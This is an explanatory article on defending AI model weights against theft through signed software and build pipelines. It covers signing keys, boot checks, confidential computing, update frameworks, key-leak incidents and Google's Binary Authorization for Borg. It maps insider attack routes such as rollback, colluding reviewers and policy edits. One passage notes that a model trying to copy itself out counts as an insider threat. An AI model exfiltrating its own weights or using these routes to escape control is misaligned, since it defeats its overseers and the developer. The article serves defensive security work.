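# Signed host software and the build pipeline as a route to model weights

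## How signed software gains access to model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission. To serve a model, or answer users' requests with it, a developer loads the weights onto hosts, which are physical servers, each with its own firmware and operating system. A host needs the weights in readable form to run the model, which makes it an obvious place to steal them from.

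Some operators have built hosts that nobody can log in to while they run, but engineers still write the software on those hosts. A build pipeline turns their source code into signed images (software packages with a digital signature that a host checks before running them) and delivers them. Someone who can change what the pipeline delivers can change what a host does with the weights in its memory. Security engineers limit that power in four main ways: they control who can use the signing keys, refuse code that only one person has approved, rebuild software independently to see whether the result matches, and publish every release where others can inspect it. Which of these would stop a thief depends on where in the pipeline the thief acts.

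### What removing login leaves

Google (2024) names administrative access and the software supply chain as two main ways into its production services. Logging in to a machine is a form of administrative access. With a shell (a command line on the machine), a staff member could change how a running task behaves, take credentials or leave behind a lasting foothold. On a host that serves a model, a shell with enough privileges would also give access to the memory that holds the weights.

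Google has taken shell access to production machines away from most of its staff. They instead use fixed sets of operations, or proxies that run risky commands only after a second person has approved them. A few low-level infrastructure teams keep a shell that they can open only with someone else's authorisation. A single person can get in alone only during a lockout, using keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google logs the whole session.

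AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, says that no person or system can log in to a host running its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its rented servers, or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged operations. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* adds that the hypervisor, the layer that divides one physical server among several virtual machines, has no shell and no networking stack.

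AWS can still update all of this, and it has to, because a host that nobody can patch soon becomes insecure. It can replace the entire hypervisor while customers' virtual machines keep running, and it can update the firmware of its control cards with signed packages. The promise about login describes what the current software allows, so it may not hold after an update. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports work on formally verifying the hypervisor (proving mathematically that its code behaves as specified), but such a proof covers only the code that was verified, and a later version needs its own.

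The remaining power therefore lies in the update process. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, at least one other team member or stakeholder reviews each change, as does a long-serving engineer from a special review programme. The change then goes through automated checks and a build, is signed with a private key that only the automated pipeline can reach, and is rolled out in stages. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for developers who expect attacks from the most capable states, applies the same idea more strictly. It bans interactive coding environments from the enclaves that hold weights and lets only tested and signed code run there, so a signed release is the only legitimate way for new code to get near the weights.

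Suppose an insider at an AI developer gets a new release of the serving software onto hosts of this sort. This altered release loads the weights and answers requests just as the old one did, but it also copies the weights out over the network. The question is which check, if any, would stop it from running, leaving aside for now how its author hid the extra function.

### What a signature proves

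A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. For the hash functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify an image.

Digital signatures build on this. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which every host can hold. Writing *H* for the hash function, the signer computes

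*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(image))

and ships *s* along with the image. The host hashes the image it received and computes Verify(public key, *H*(image), *s*), which comes out as accept or reject. Without the private key nobody can produce an *s* that the host will accept, and an *s* made for one image fails on any other. So a valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key approved exactly these bytes. Whether the bytes do anything harmful plays no part in the calculation. If the altered release gets a signature, it verifies as well as any honest release ever did.

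The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) acknowledges that a signature ties an author's identity to a claim that can turn out to be false, and that the remedy is to trust that author less in future. That is reasonable between companies that deal with each other for years, but it comes too late to stop a thief, who needs the hosts to accept only one release to get the weights.

Developers can also sign the weights themselves, but this doesn't prevent theft. Google, together with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, has released a stable library for signing models. It lets users confirm that they have exactly the model its developers made, so nobody can alter the weights or plant code in the file between training and use without being detected. A stolen copy has the same hash as the original, so it passes the same check on the thief's machine, and a buyer could use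 the signature to confirm that the copy is genuine. Encryption protects against copying, but only while the weights stay encrypted.

### From power-on to the serving program

A processor runs whatever instructions it loads first, so a chain of checks has to start from something an attacker can't easily rewrite. That starting point is the hardware root of trust, a small chip or part of a chip that holds its own keys and begins from code or circuitry fixed at manufacture. Google's chip, Titan, sits between the flash memory that stores a machine's boot firmware and the devices that read that memory, including the main processor. In AWS's design, a security chip holds the main processors in reset until a separate controller has booted, checked itself and then verified the rest of the firmware.

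Google (2024), describing how it enforces boot integrity, gives the sequence from there:

1. Titan's hardware measures Titan's own bootloader, which measures Titan's firmware and checks its signature and version number. (A measurement is a hash of a piece of software that hardware records as the software loads.)
2. Titan measures the machine's boot firmware, which comprises the BIOS and the bootloader.
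3. The boot firmware measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, or a hypervisor if there is one, and hands over control.
4. The kernel or hypervisor measures and starts the programs above it. On a host for AI models, these include the serving software.

In verified boot, often called secure boot, each stage of the boot chain checks the signature on the next and refuses to start it if the check fails. Google requires signatures over the BIOS, bootloader, kernel and base operating system image. In measured boot, each stage records the hash of the next and then starts it anyway, so measured boot blocks nothing unless something else acts on the record.

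Every Google machine needs a credential to identify itself to other machines. Google encrypts the credential with a key that Titan will use only if the recorded measurements fit a set policy. A machine with a kernel that doesn't fit the policy can still boot, but it can't decrypt its credential, so it gets no work or user data until automated repair fixes it. AWS has a similar check at an earlier point. If the firmware on its controller has changed, the controller doesn't get the keys for the next batch of data, and AWS takes the machine out of service.

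Verified boot and measured boot protect well against someone who tampers with firmware on the circuit board or installs their own kernel, but they do very little against a release that was altered before it was approved. Verified boot compares a signature with a list of approved keys, measured boot compares a hash with a list of approved hashes, and the operator writes both lists. In Google's procedure, the system that manages machines announces which versions it will install, and the credential system issues new credentials to match. If an insider hid the copying function in a kernel that became the intended version, hosts running that kernel would get credentials, and hosts still running the unaltered old kernel would lose theirs.

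### Where the weights are readable

Serving a model requires doing arithmetic with the actual values of its weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, judges them too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. So the weights have to be unencrypted somewhere on the host.

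On an ordinary host, several layers of software can read the model weights. The serving program decrypts them into main memory and passes them to the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic. The kernel manages all of that memory and can read it, as can any hypervisor beneath it.

Confidential computing shrinks the area. The hardware fences off part of the memory so that the host's kernel and hypervisor can't read it, and a key service hands over the decryption key only to software whose measurement it recognises. Fencing off the processor's memory isn't enough, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out, because the weights also pass through GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* accordingly puts both inside the boundary. For a model that runs in a virtual machine, the result looks like this:

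| Layer | Ordinary host | Host with protected processor and GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | Ciphertext, if the developer encrypts the weights | Ciphertext |
| Host kernel and hypervisor | Can read the weights | Can't, barring a flaw in the protection |
| Kernel inside the model's virtual machine | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |
| Serving program | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |
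| Accelerator and the code it runs | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |

Designers can shorten the right-hand column further. If the hardware protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, the inner kernel can be removed from the column. If the accelerator decrypts the weights itself, the serving program on the main processor can be removed too, because it only forwards ciphertext. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that decrypt the weights themselves but find that commercial ones fall short: on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification still depend on the main processor's protected environment. Even with better chips, whatever code runs on the accelerator can read the weights. In the same draft, they warn that someone could combine authorised operations into a sequence that carries data out, and that current products have no mechanism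 to prevent this.

The altered release belongs in the row for the serving program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this program must be able to decrypt the weights but must do nothing with them beyond what serving requires. Hardware can enforce who gets the key but can't verify that the program then uses the weights only for serving, so they want every party to be able to audit the source code. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that its confidential virtual machines don't protect against, including vulnerable serving code, a compromised administrator of the key service, and a malicious image supplied by the model provider. An insider who controls the developer's releases counts as the model provider for this purpose.

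### Five places to intervene

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification that grew out of Google's internal controls. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* sorts attacks on software by the pipeline stage where they happen. Five places in the pipeline matter to someone trying to obtain model weights.

The most direct route is through the source code. An insider submits an ordinary change that includes code to copy the weights, and the reviewer approves it, perhaps because they miss that code or don't really read the change.

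An insider can also leave the source clean and tamper with the build so that the finished image contains something the source doesn't. Pattern Labs and Anthropic regard the build environment as an especially attractive target because it produces the program that will decrypt the weights. The build tools are also a target. The two companies cite a talk at the 2016 Black Hat security conference whose speakers found that enclave build utilities were being downloaded from the vendor's site over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

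At the third place, signing, an insider bypasses the source and build steps and gets an image from elsewhere signed with the key. Storing the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key, prevents theft of the key but does not determine who may request a signature.

Access to the weights also depends on deployment policy, the rules that decide which software may run with access to protected data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who can edit the rules for the decryption key can in effect decrypt the weights, even if the rules are currently correct. In their example, someone who steals an administrator account at a cloud provider can gain decryption rights with a single edit, without changing the serving software.

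Finally, an insider can use rollback, which doesn't require getting new code signed. They install an older release that has a valid signature and a known weakness, then exploit the weakness to run their own code next to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this danger for retired enclaves that still have access to the decryption key. Operators can make hosts refuse old versions, but they still need to be able to return to some earlier releases. AWS's deployment system, for example, rolls back automatically when a new version causes problems.

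### Four insiders

How many of these places an insider can reach depends on their job. A lone engineer can propose code but needs someone else's approval, so they can tamper only with the source and must get the change past a reviewer. If the operator lets any engineer reinstall a past release, the lone engineer can also use rollback. Two colluding insiders can approve each other's changes, and their altered release then passes every review check in the pipeline because two authorised people approved it.

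A pipeline administrator runs the source, build or policy systems and can change the rules that others must follow. SLSA gives the example of an administrator who turns off the review requirement, pushes a change and turns the requirement back on.

These descriptions concern what an account can do, regardless of who controls it. An outsider using a lone engineer's stolen credentials therefore counts as a lone engineer, and so does an AI agent that writes code. Thiergart and colleagues count models that might try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, and SLSA calls for two people to review a change even when a robot wrote it.

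The fourth insider, the key custodian, can authorise use of a signing key. A custodian acting alone could have the altered release signed without any reviewer seeing it and without the build system producing it. The custodian would still need a way to get the image onto a host, and whether the host then runs it depends on whether the deployment policy requires anything beyond a valid signature.

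## Controlling who can use the signing keys

If an insider tampers with the source code or the build, hosts still won't run the result until it has a valid signature. The signing keys are therefore a good place to concentrate defenses. A large AI developer has too many engineers and machines to watch them all closely, but it needs only a handful of signing keys, and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to access them.

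The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) compares a cloud provider's signing keys to crown jewels, because someone who holds one can grant themselves access to everything that trusts it. An operator therefore has to decide where to keep each key, how many people are needed to use it, and how to withdraw it when something goes wrong.

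### Keeping the key inside a device

A hardware security module (HSM) generates the private key internally and keeps it there. To get a signature, a program authenticates to the HSM and submits a hash, and the HSM returns the signature. An attacker who breaks into the signing server can't copy the key, so they can request signatures only until the operator removes them, and each request can leave a log entry. An attacker who had a copy of the key could keep signing for years without leaving any trace on the operator's systems.

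The protection depends on nobody taking the key out, but owners sometimes need to, for backups or to change hardware. eMudhra mishandled such a transfer. It is an Indian certificate authority, a company that vouches for other organisations' public keys, and major browsers and operating systems trusted it by default. On 30 April 2025 its staff generated keys in one manufacturer's HSMs and, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, wrote their own script to move them to another manufacturer's. They turned off the first device's certified security mode for the transfer, and a faulty line in the script cut some of the keys to a single byte.

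Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports eight affected keys, two of them for code signing. Each was a number below 256, so anyone could work it out from the public certificate in under a second. The certificates were public for about 18 months and passed two rounds of audits before an outside researcher noticed the flaw in October 2026. eMudhra maintains it never used the keys to issue certificates to customers. Its key ceremony lacked a simple check comparing the key in each certificate with the key the HSM had originally generated.

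### Requiring several custodians

An HSM can also require several people to approve a signature. Under an *m*-of-*n* rule, *n* custodians each hold a credential, and the device signs only when *m* of them present theirs. Operators tend to reserve this rule for root keys, which certify all the other keys and are rarely used. A root key can stay offline, in an HSM with no network connection, kept in a safe between signing ceremonies.

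Let *p* be the probability that a given custodian is corruptible, whether through bribery, coercion or the theft of their credential. If custodians fail independently of one another, the probability that at least *m* of them fail is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Take five custodians with *p* = 2%. For a 3-of-5 rule the first term is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.0077%, and the remaining terms bring the total to about 0.008%. If any one of the five can sign alone, the probability is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which is roughly 1,200 times higher. It is also nearly five times worse than trusting a single person with the key, so an operator that hands out signing rights for convenience pays heavily for it.

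The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that custodians are compromised independently. All five may carry tokens issued by the same administrator, plug them into the same laptop or answer to the same executive. Suppose that one-twentieth of each custodian's 2% risk comes from a cause that would compromise all five at once. The table shows the effect. It also shows the chance that enough custodians are available on a given day if each is unreachable one day in ten.

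| Custodians needed | Rule fails, all risks independent | Rule fails, one-twentieth of risk shared | Enough custodians available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 9.2% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.45% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.11% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 0.10% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 0.10% | 59.0% |

That small shared risk makes the 3-of-5 rule about 14 times more likely to fail. Requiring a fourth or fifth custodian then adds almost no protection and makes the keys considerably less available. The money would be better spent on giving custodians separate equipment, separate managers and separate ways to check what they are signing. eMudhra's faulty script was a shared cause of this kind, because more people in the room wouldn't have helped if they had all relied on its output.

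With an ordinary HSM quorum, one device still holds the whole key, so custodians have to trust the device and whoever configures its quorum rule. Threshold signatures avoid this by splitting the key *k* itself. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the person setting it up picks a random quadratic, *f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax* + *bx*², with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime, and gives custodian *i* the value *f*(*i*). Three points determine a quadratic, so any three custodians hold enough to recover *k*. For custodians 1, 2 and 3,

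*k* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3).

Two points leave every value of *k* equally likely.

The custodians can sign without recovering *k*. In the BLS scheme (named after its inventors Boneh, Lynn and Shacham), a signature is *k* times *h*, where *h* is a point on an elliptic curve that anyone can compute from the message. Each custodian computes *f*(*i*)*h* on their own machine, and 3*f*(1)*h* − 3*f*(2)*h* + *f*(3)*h* equals *kh*. The host receives one ordinary signature, which suits boot firmware that can check only one. But a BLS signature of this kind doesn't reveal which three custodians took part, so the operator has to record that separately.

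### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for software update systems, designed on the assumption that attackers will sometimes obtain keys. It divides signing authority among four main roles, each with its own keys and threshold (the minimum number of keys that must sign). Custodians sign small metadata files containing hashes, version numbers and expiry dates, rather than signing each image directly.

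| Role | What its metadata contains | Where its keys belong | What a thief with enough of its keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys and the threshold for every role | Offline | Replace all the other keys, and so approve any software |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that hosts may install | Offline | Approve an altered release, once the snapshot and timestamp metadata list it |
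| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Offline | Little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | Online, signing automatically | Hide new releases until the other metadata expires |

A host starts with a trusted copy of the root metadata. At each update it fetches the timestamp file, then the snapshot file, then the targets file, and checks that enough distinct keys have signed each one, that its version number hasn't gone down, and that it hasn't expired. It then hashes the image and looks for that hash in the targets file. It stops if any check fails. An insider trying to get the altered release onto a host would need the targets custodians to sign a file listing the release's hash.

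Expiry dates help a host detect when someone is blocking updates to keep it on a vulnerable release. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* recommends a short expiry for the timestamp file and frequent automatic signing, which is why its key has to be online. If the file lasts a day, a host that can't get a new one will detect the problem within about a day. The framework leaves the response to the operator. An operator protecting model weights would presumably want to cut off the host's access to the weights until it can update again.

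TUF also supports separate keys for each product. The targets role can delegate part of its authority, so one set of keys approves network firmware, another approves kernels and a third approves serving software. A thief who steals the network firmware key then can't use it to sign serving software. Having fewer keys makes them easier to guard, but the loss of one then affects far more devices. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes this trade-off, drawing on firmware scans at the security company Binarly. Acer has used six master keys across all its firmware in Binarly's collection, while Lenovo has used many more.

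TUF forbids online keys for any role that hosts ultimately trust for the files they install, which conflicts with how large operators release software. For example, the key that AWS's pipeline uses to sign Nitro updates is an online key in TUF's sense. Gathering three custodians for every release would be slow for a developer that ships several times a day. A developer could keep human signing for the few programs that can read the weights and let the pipeline sign everything else, but those few include the serving software, which developers probably want to change often.

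### Retiring keys and old releases

Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, so that a stolen copy eventually stops working even if nobody notices the theft. TUF does this with numbered root files. A host accepts version *N* + 1 only if a threshold of the old keys and a threshold of the new keys have both signed it. If version 1 needs two signatures and version 2 needs three, version 2 must carry at least two from the first set and three from the second. A host that has been switched off for a year can step through the versions one at a time, checking each against the keys it already trusts, until it reaches the current keys.

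In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft believes is based in China, broke into Microsoft's email service and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group got in with login tokens it had signed with a stolen Microsoft key from 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021. But the company rotated its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped rotating them after a major outage linked to that process. It also had no alert for ageing keys, so the stolen key was still valid more than two years after its planned retirement.

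Microsoft hadn't kept its keys properly separate either. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business accounts too. The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion first. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had leaked, but nine months later it still couldn't tell the Board how or when it happened. The key signed login tokens rather than software, but a host that checks image signatures depends on the signing keys in the same way.

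The Board concluded that continued rotation would have made the stolen key invalid by 2023. This is good evidence that rotation helps against a thief who waits, but it would do much less against someone who steals a signing key and uses it the same week.

Revocation withdraws trust from a key, or from a particular image, before it expires. Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June 2023, and the group soon resorted to phishing. Microsoft could act that quickly because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. Revocation is slow and incomplete when the checks run on other people's machines. Apple blocked eMudhra's weak certificates in its browser and mail program within days, but iTnews reports that command-line tools on the same computers kept accepting them until a later system update.

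Boot software has had the same problem. Matrosov and Pagani compared Microsoft's copy of the list of forbidden boot programs with the copy from the UEFI Forum, which maintains the standard for boot firmware. The Forum's copy lacked several entries, so for more than six months any manufacturer that used it was exposed to a publicly known way to bypass secure boot. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* reported that attackers with administrator access to diplomatic networks in Central Asia had bypassed secure boot using boot files whose signatures nobody had revoked.

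Revoking old releases one by one is laborious, but an anti-rollback counter can block many of them with a single number. Each signed image includes a security version *v*, and the host's hardware stores a counter *c*. The host runs the image only if *v* ≥ *c*. When a release fixes a dangerous flaw, the operator raises *c* to that release's *v*, and the hardware provides no way to lower it again (some chips burn a fuse for each step). TUF makes a similar comparison in software, using version numbers saved on the host. Those numbers may be lost if someone wipes and reinstalls the host, which is a good reason to keep the counter in hardware.

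Raising the counter also stops the operator from going back to an older release, so raising it too early would block automatic rollbacks like AWS's. Operators therefore have a reason to wait until a fix has run well for a while, and until they raise the counter, an insider can still install the flawed release.

### Firmware keys that someone else holds

Hardware manufacturers write some of the code on every host and sign it with their own keys. This code typically includes the processor's microcode (low-level code that controls how instructions behave) and the accelerators' firmware. It may also include the firmware of the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's circuit board that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. The host's owner can't control who can use these keys and often can't see the source code.

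Manufacturers have guarded some of these keys badly. Intel Boot Guard verifies a machine's earliest firmware against a key whose hash the manufacturer has fused into the hardware. In April 2023 a ransomware group attacked the computer maker MSI and later published 1.5 terabytes of its data. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the archive held four Boot Guard private keys covering 116 devices, 27 firmware signing keys covering 57 products, and another Intel key that affected 14 devices from different manufacturers. Since the archive contained the private keys, MSI must have kept copies in ordinary files, where an HSM could not protect them.

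A fused hash is hard to change, so the damage from a leaked key may last as long as the machines do. Matrosov and Pagani found firmware released in 2025 that still relied on leaked Boot Guard keys. Keys have also leaked from sources other than MSI. A 2022 leak exposed keys for 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, and in 2025 two Boot Guard private keys turned up in a firmware update package for Clevo devices.

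In a case that Binarly named PKfail, manufacturers failed to create their own secret key. Secure boot on PCs and many servers depends on a Platform Key, whose holder can rewrite the lists of permitted and forbidden boot software. The firmware supplier American Megatrends included a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in its sample code, presumably expecting manufacturers to replace it, but hundreds of products shipped with it. Binarly (2025) traces the leak of the key's private half to a code repository that appeared in January 2023, about 18 months before Binarly disclosed the problem.

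Around a tenth of the firmware in Binarly's collection used an untrusted Platform Key. The release dates ranged from May 2012 to June 2024, according to Candid.Technology. A release check that rejected any image containing a test key would have caught the problem. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the response to software flaws, told owners to install new firmware and pointed them to a tool for replacing the key. By early 2025, Binarly had found no newly released devices with the problem.

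Test keys have also appeared in hardware much closer to the kind that serves models. Matrosov and Pagani found that Supermicro had signed part of the management firmware on some of its servers with a key marked as a test key. Supermicro answered that the key hadn't leaked and that it guarded test keys as carefully as production keys. The researchers accepted that the key hadn't leaked but doubted that it was guarded so carefully, and months later it was still in use. A customer who runs these servers has no way to check who is right. Matrosov and Pagani also describe how Google's security team found that AMD processors used an example key from a public standards document when checking microcode, which let a privileged attacker load their own microcode.

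A developer can use measured boot and its deployment policy to withhold the weights from any host whose firmware hash it hasn't approved, so a new vendor release can't reach the weights without the developer's agreement. But the developer may be approving firmware it can't read, and SLSA acknowledges that it has no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software. Google and AWS have reduced their exposure by designing their own security chips, but that takes a chip-design team, and the accelerators in the same hosts may still run another company's firmware.

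### Signing whatever the pipeline submits

The main objection to relying on key custody is that, even when the operator does everything right, an HSM signs any hash that an authorised caller submits and can't inspect the image behind it. In a modern pipeline the authorised caller is usually a program. An insider who can get the altered release into that program's queue receives a valid signature without access to the key. The SolarWinds attack was similar, in that intruders altered updates during the build and customers received them signed.

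Human custodians don't solve this by themselves. Three honest people at a signing ceremony see a hash and a description of the release. They can confirm that the hash matches the file the pipeline gave them, but they can't read millions of machine instructions to find out what the file does. The 0.008% figure covers corrupt custodians but not honest ones who approve a release they shouldn't.

Two cases from 2026 show how much attackers can do by misusing a signing process without stealing the keys. In April, attackers sent a malicious file to support staff at DigiCert, a large certificate authority, and took over two of their computers. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) explains that this let them see initialisation codes for code-signing certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. Anyone with a code and an approved order could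 collect the certificate, and the attackers used theirs to sign malware. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attackers. It missed one of the infected computers for almost two weeks and found it only with an outside researcher's help.

The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026) reports that the security company Expel attributes the attack to a Chinese cybercrime group. The group used modified versions of widely available malware. DigiCert lacked a second confirmation, inaccessible to its support staff, that the person collecting a certificate was the customer who had ordered it.

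The other case involved Microsoft's signing service. TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service* describes a group that allegedly used stolen identities to open hundreds of accounts, created more than 1,000 certificates and sold signatures to ransomware gangs. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, but the group could keep creating new ones. The operation ran until Microsoft disrupted it in May 2026. The signing service needed better identity checks, and it evidently had no effective check on what its customers were signing.

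An AI developer can protect its hosts from both of these failures by having them trust only its own keys. TUF requires this and accepts no authority from external certificate systems. The developer's pipeline then becomes the signing service that an insider would try to misuse.

Defenders of key custody have a good reply, which is to make a signature conditional on where the image came from. The signing service asks for a provenance statement, the build system's signed record of how it made the image, and goes through these steps:

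1. It verifies the build system's signature on the statement.
2. It hashes the image and confirms that the statement is about that exact image.
3. It compares the source repository, branch and build instructions in the statement with a fixed list for that product.
4. If everything matches, it asks the HSM to sign.

An image that an insider built on their own laptop fails at the first step. SLSA defends this approach under the heading "Trust platforms, verify artifacts". Security engineers study one build platform thoroughly and decide to trust the key it uses to sign provenance statements. Software then checks every image. SLSA also recommends requiring explicit evidence with each image rather than assuming that access permissions block every other route to release.

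The check works against images from outside the pipeline, but it also adds a key to protect. The build platform must sign its statements automatically, so it needs an online key that build jobs cannot steal. Someone must also maintain the list used in the third step. An administrator who can edit that list alone, or custodians who can send requests straight to the HSM, can bypass the check. The operator can close both gaps by having the HSM accept requests only from the signing service and by requiring the same 3-of-5 approval to change the service as to use a root key.

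### What each insider can still do

These rules restrict key custodians the most. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a custodian can't sign without two others, and the HSM prevents custodians from taking the key to use later. If the signing service requires provenance, even three corrupt custodians would have to alter the service before it would sign an image built elsewhere, and the other two might notice. Custodians at a hardware vendor are bound only by the vendor's rules, which the developer can't set and may never learn.

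Keeping the signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM) doesn't stop a pipeline administrator if the HSM signs whatever the pipeline submits. A provenance check stops an administrator who controls only the storage or delivery of finished images, but one who runs the build platform can make it sign a false provenance statement. To guard against that, the operator needs people who don't run the build platform to run the signing service, and an independent way to check what the platform produced.

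A colluding pair can get an altered release signed without giving the signing system false information. Once they have approved their own change, the official build system builds it and the provenance statement is accurate, so the service signs the release.

With key custody in place, the lone engineer can't sign a private image, and an anti-rollback counter stops them from reinstalling a release that the operator has retired. Their remaining route is to put the copying code into an ordinary change and get someone to approve it, after which the pipeline will have it signed like any other release.

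## How Google blocks code that no second person has approved

Requiring a second person to approve every code change stops a lone engineer only if unapproved code has no other way onto the hosts. Many companies enforce this review in the source repository, where it controls what enters the official code. An engineer with permission to start programs on production machines can bypass the repository and run something they built themselves. *Deploying Code*, a book chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and other Google engineers, therefore recommends checking the software itself when someone tries to deploy it, however trusted that person is.

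Google uses Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) to block code that no second person has approved. Borg is the system that assigns programs to Google's machines, and it runs the BAB check before starting a program. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains that Google introduced BAB so that no single person could change production code without approval. The chance that a company employs someone malicious rises as the company grows.

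Google last updated its main public description of BAB in May 2024 and warns that its systems may have changed since. In November 2025, *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) still described the check as crucial to running Borg, which by then launched more than four billion containers a week. Most of the article, though, is about a version that Google sells to cloud customers.

### From a code change to a running job

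By default, code at Google goes through four steps before it can touch sensitive data:

1. **Review.** An engineer proposes a change to the central source repository. At least one other engineer must approve it, and the owners of the affected system must agree.
2. **Build.** A central build system compiles the source in an isolated environment and produces a signed provenance statement, which lists the sources, the dependencies, the build settings and the hash of each output.
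3. **Container.** The build system packs the program into a container image, which staff replace as a whole rather than edit. Someone then submits it to Borg as a job, along with a configuration that specifies the image and its settings.
4. **Service identity.** The job runs under an account that belongs to a service rather than a person. Other services use this identity to decide what the job may read.

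The build system has to protect itself from the engineers who use it, because builds run commands they wrote. Spradlin and colleagues warn that a malicious command could steal the signing key or put false information in the provenance statement. They recommend that a trusted program start each build and sign the statement, while the engineers' commands run in a separate environment with no access to the key.

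Suppose an AI developer set up its model serving in this way, and only an identity called "model-server" could fetch the weights. When someone submits a job to run as model-server, Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, queries BAB to check whether the image and configuration meet the policy for that identity. If they do, Borg Prime gives the job a certificate that proves its identity to other services. Otherwise, Borg does not start the job, even if the person who submitted it has full permission to run jobs as model-server. A copy of the altered release started some other way would have no certificate, so the storage system would not give it the weights.

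When Google announced BAB in December 2019, it said that trusting a service would now mean trusting a specific piece of reviewed code instead of everyone with the privileges to run programs in the service's name. BAB is part of BeyondProd, a wider Google design in which trust between services depends on the origin of their code and the state of their hosts instead of their place on the network. A storage service can treat a job's valid certificate as evidence that the job passed BAB and that its host passed the boot checks.

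Google makes a similar check before signing Chrome, which runs on computers that Borg doesn't control. According to *The Chromium Chronicle #23* (Mukherjee, 2021), a policy service examines each build's provenance. On its own machines, Google can wait until deployment, when it knows which data the software will reach. It can then apply a loose policy to a program in testing and a strict one to the same program in production. Spradlin and colleagues add that tying each service to its source repository with signatures alone would require a separate key for every repository. The pipeline would have to pick the right key each time, and it's difficult to verify that it does.

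### The default policy

Every service on Borg must have a policy, and Google's default policy has three requirements. The code must be auditable, meaning that the provenance statement traces the image back to readable source, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The code must be submitted, meaning that the build system took it from a specified place in the official repository, which generally implies that someone reviewed it. The configuration must also be submitted, so nobody can change a setting at launch without review.

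The configuration rule covers something that many companies overlook. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never release a program built from their own edited copy of the code may deploy an edited setting without hesitating. A setting can do damage, for example by turning on debugging features in production that were meant only for testing.

The table shows how the default policy would treat five jobs that an insider might submit to run as model-server.

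| Job | Auditable | Code submitted | Configuration submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered release, built on the insider's laptop | No | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Altered release, built by the official system from an unapproved change | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Approved release, started with an unapproved setting | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Altered release, built from a change that a reviewer approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
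| Old approved release with a known weakness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |

Google lets some services use a policy that requires only auditable code. Under that policy the second job would run too, so one person could run code that nobody else had seen. Google would have the source, which would help investigators, but only after the weights had been stolen.

The old release passes because none of the default requirements concerns age. Spradlin and colleagues suggest rules that would block it, such as requiring a sufficiently recent version or a vulnerability scan within a set number of days. A team that serves models would need to add a rule like this to the defaults, while still allowing a return to last week's release if today's breaks.

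Google treats each policy as code, so no engineer can change or disable one without review. BAB also checks running jobs against the current policy at least once a day. If a job breaks the policy, perhaps because the policy has changed or because someone used an emergency procedure, BAB notifies the service's owners.

The daily check raises an alarm but does not stop the job, and whether a day is soon enough depends on how fast someone can copy the weights out. The insider may also be one of the owners who receive the notice. Google says in a description of privileged access, last updated in February 2025, that a central security team also monitors logs of exceptions, which is better suited to catching someone on the service's own team.

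### The emergency override

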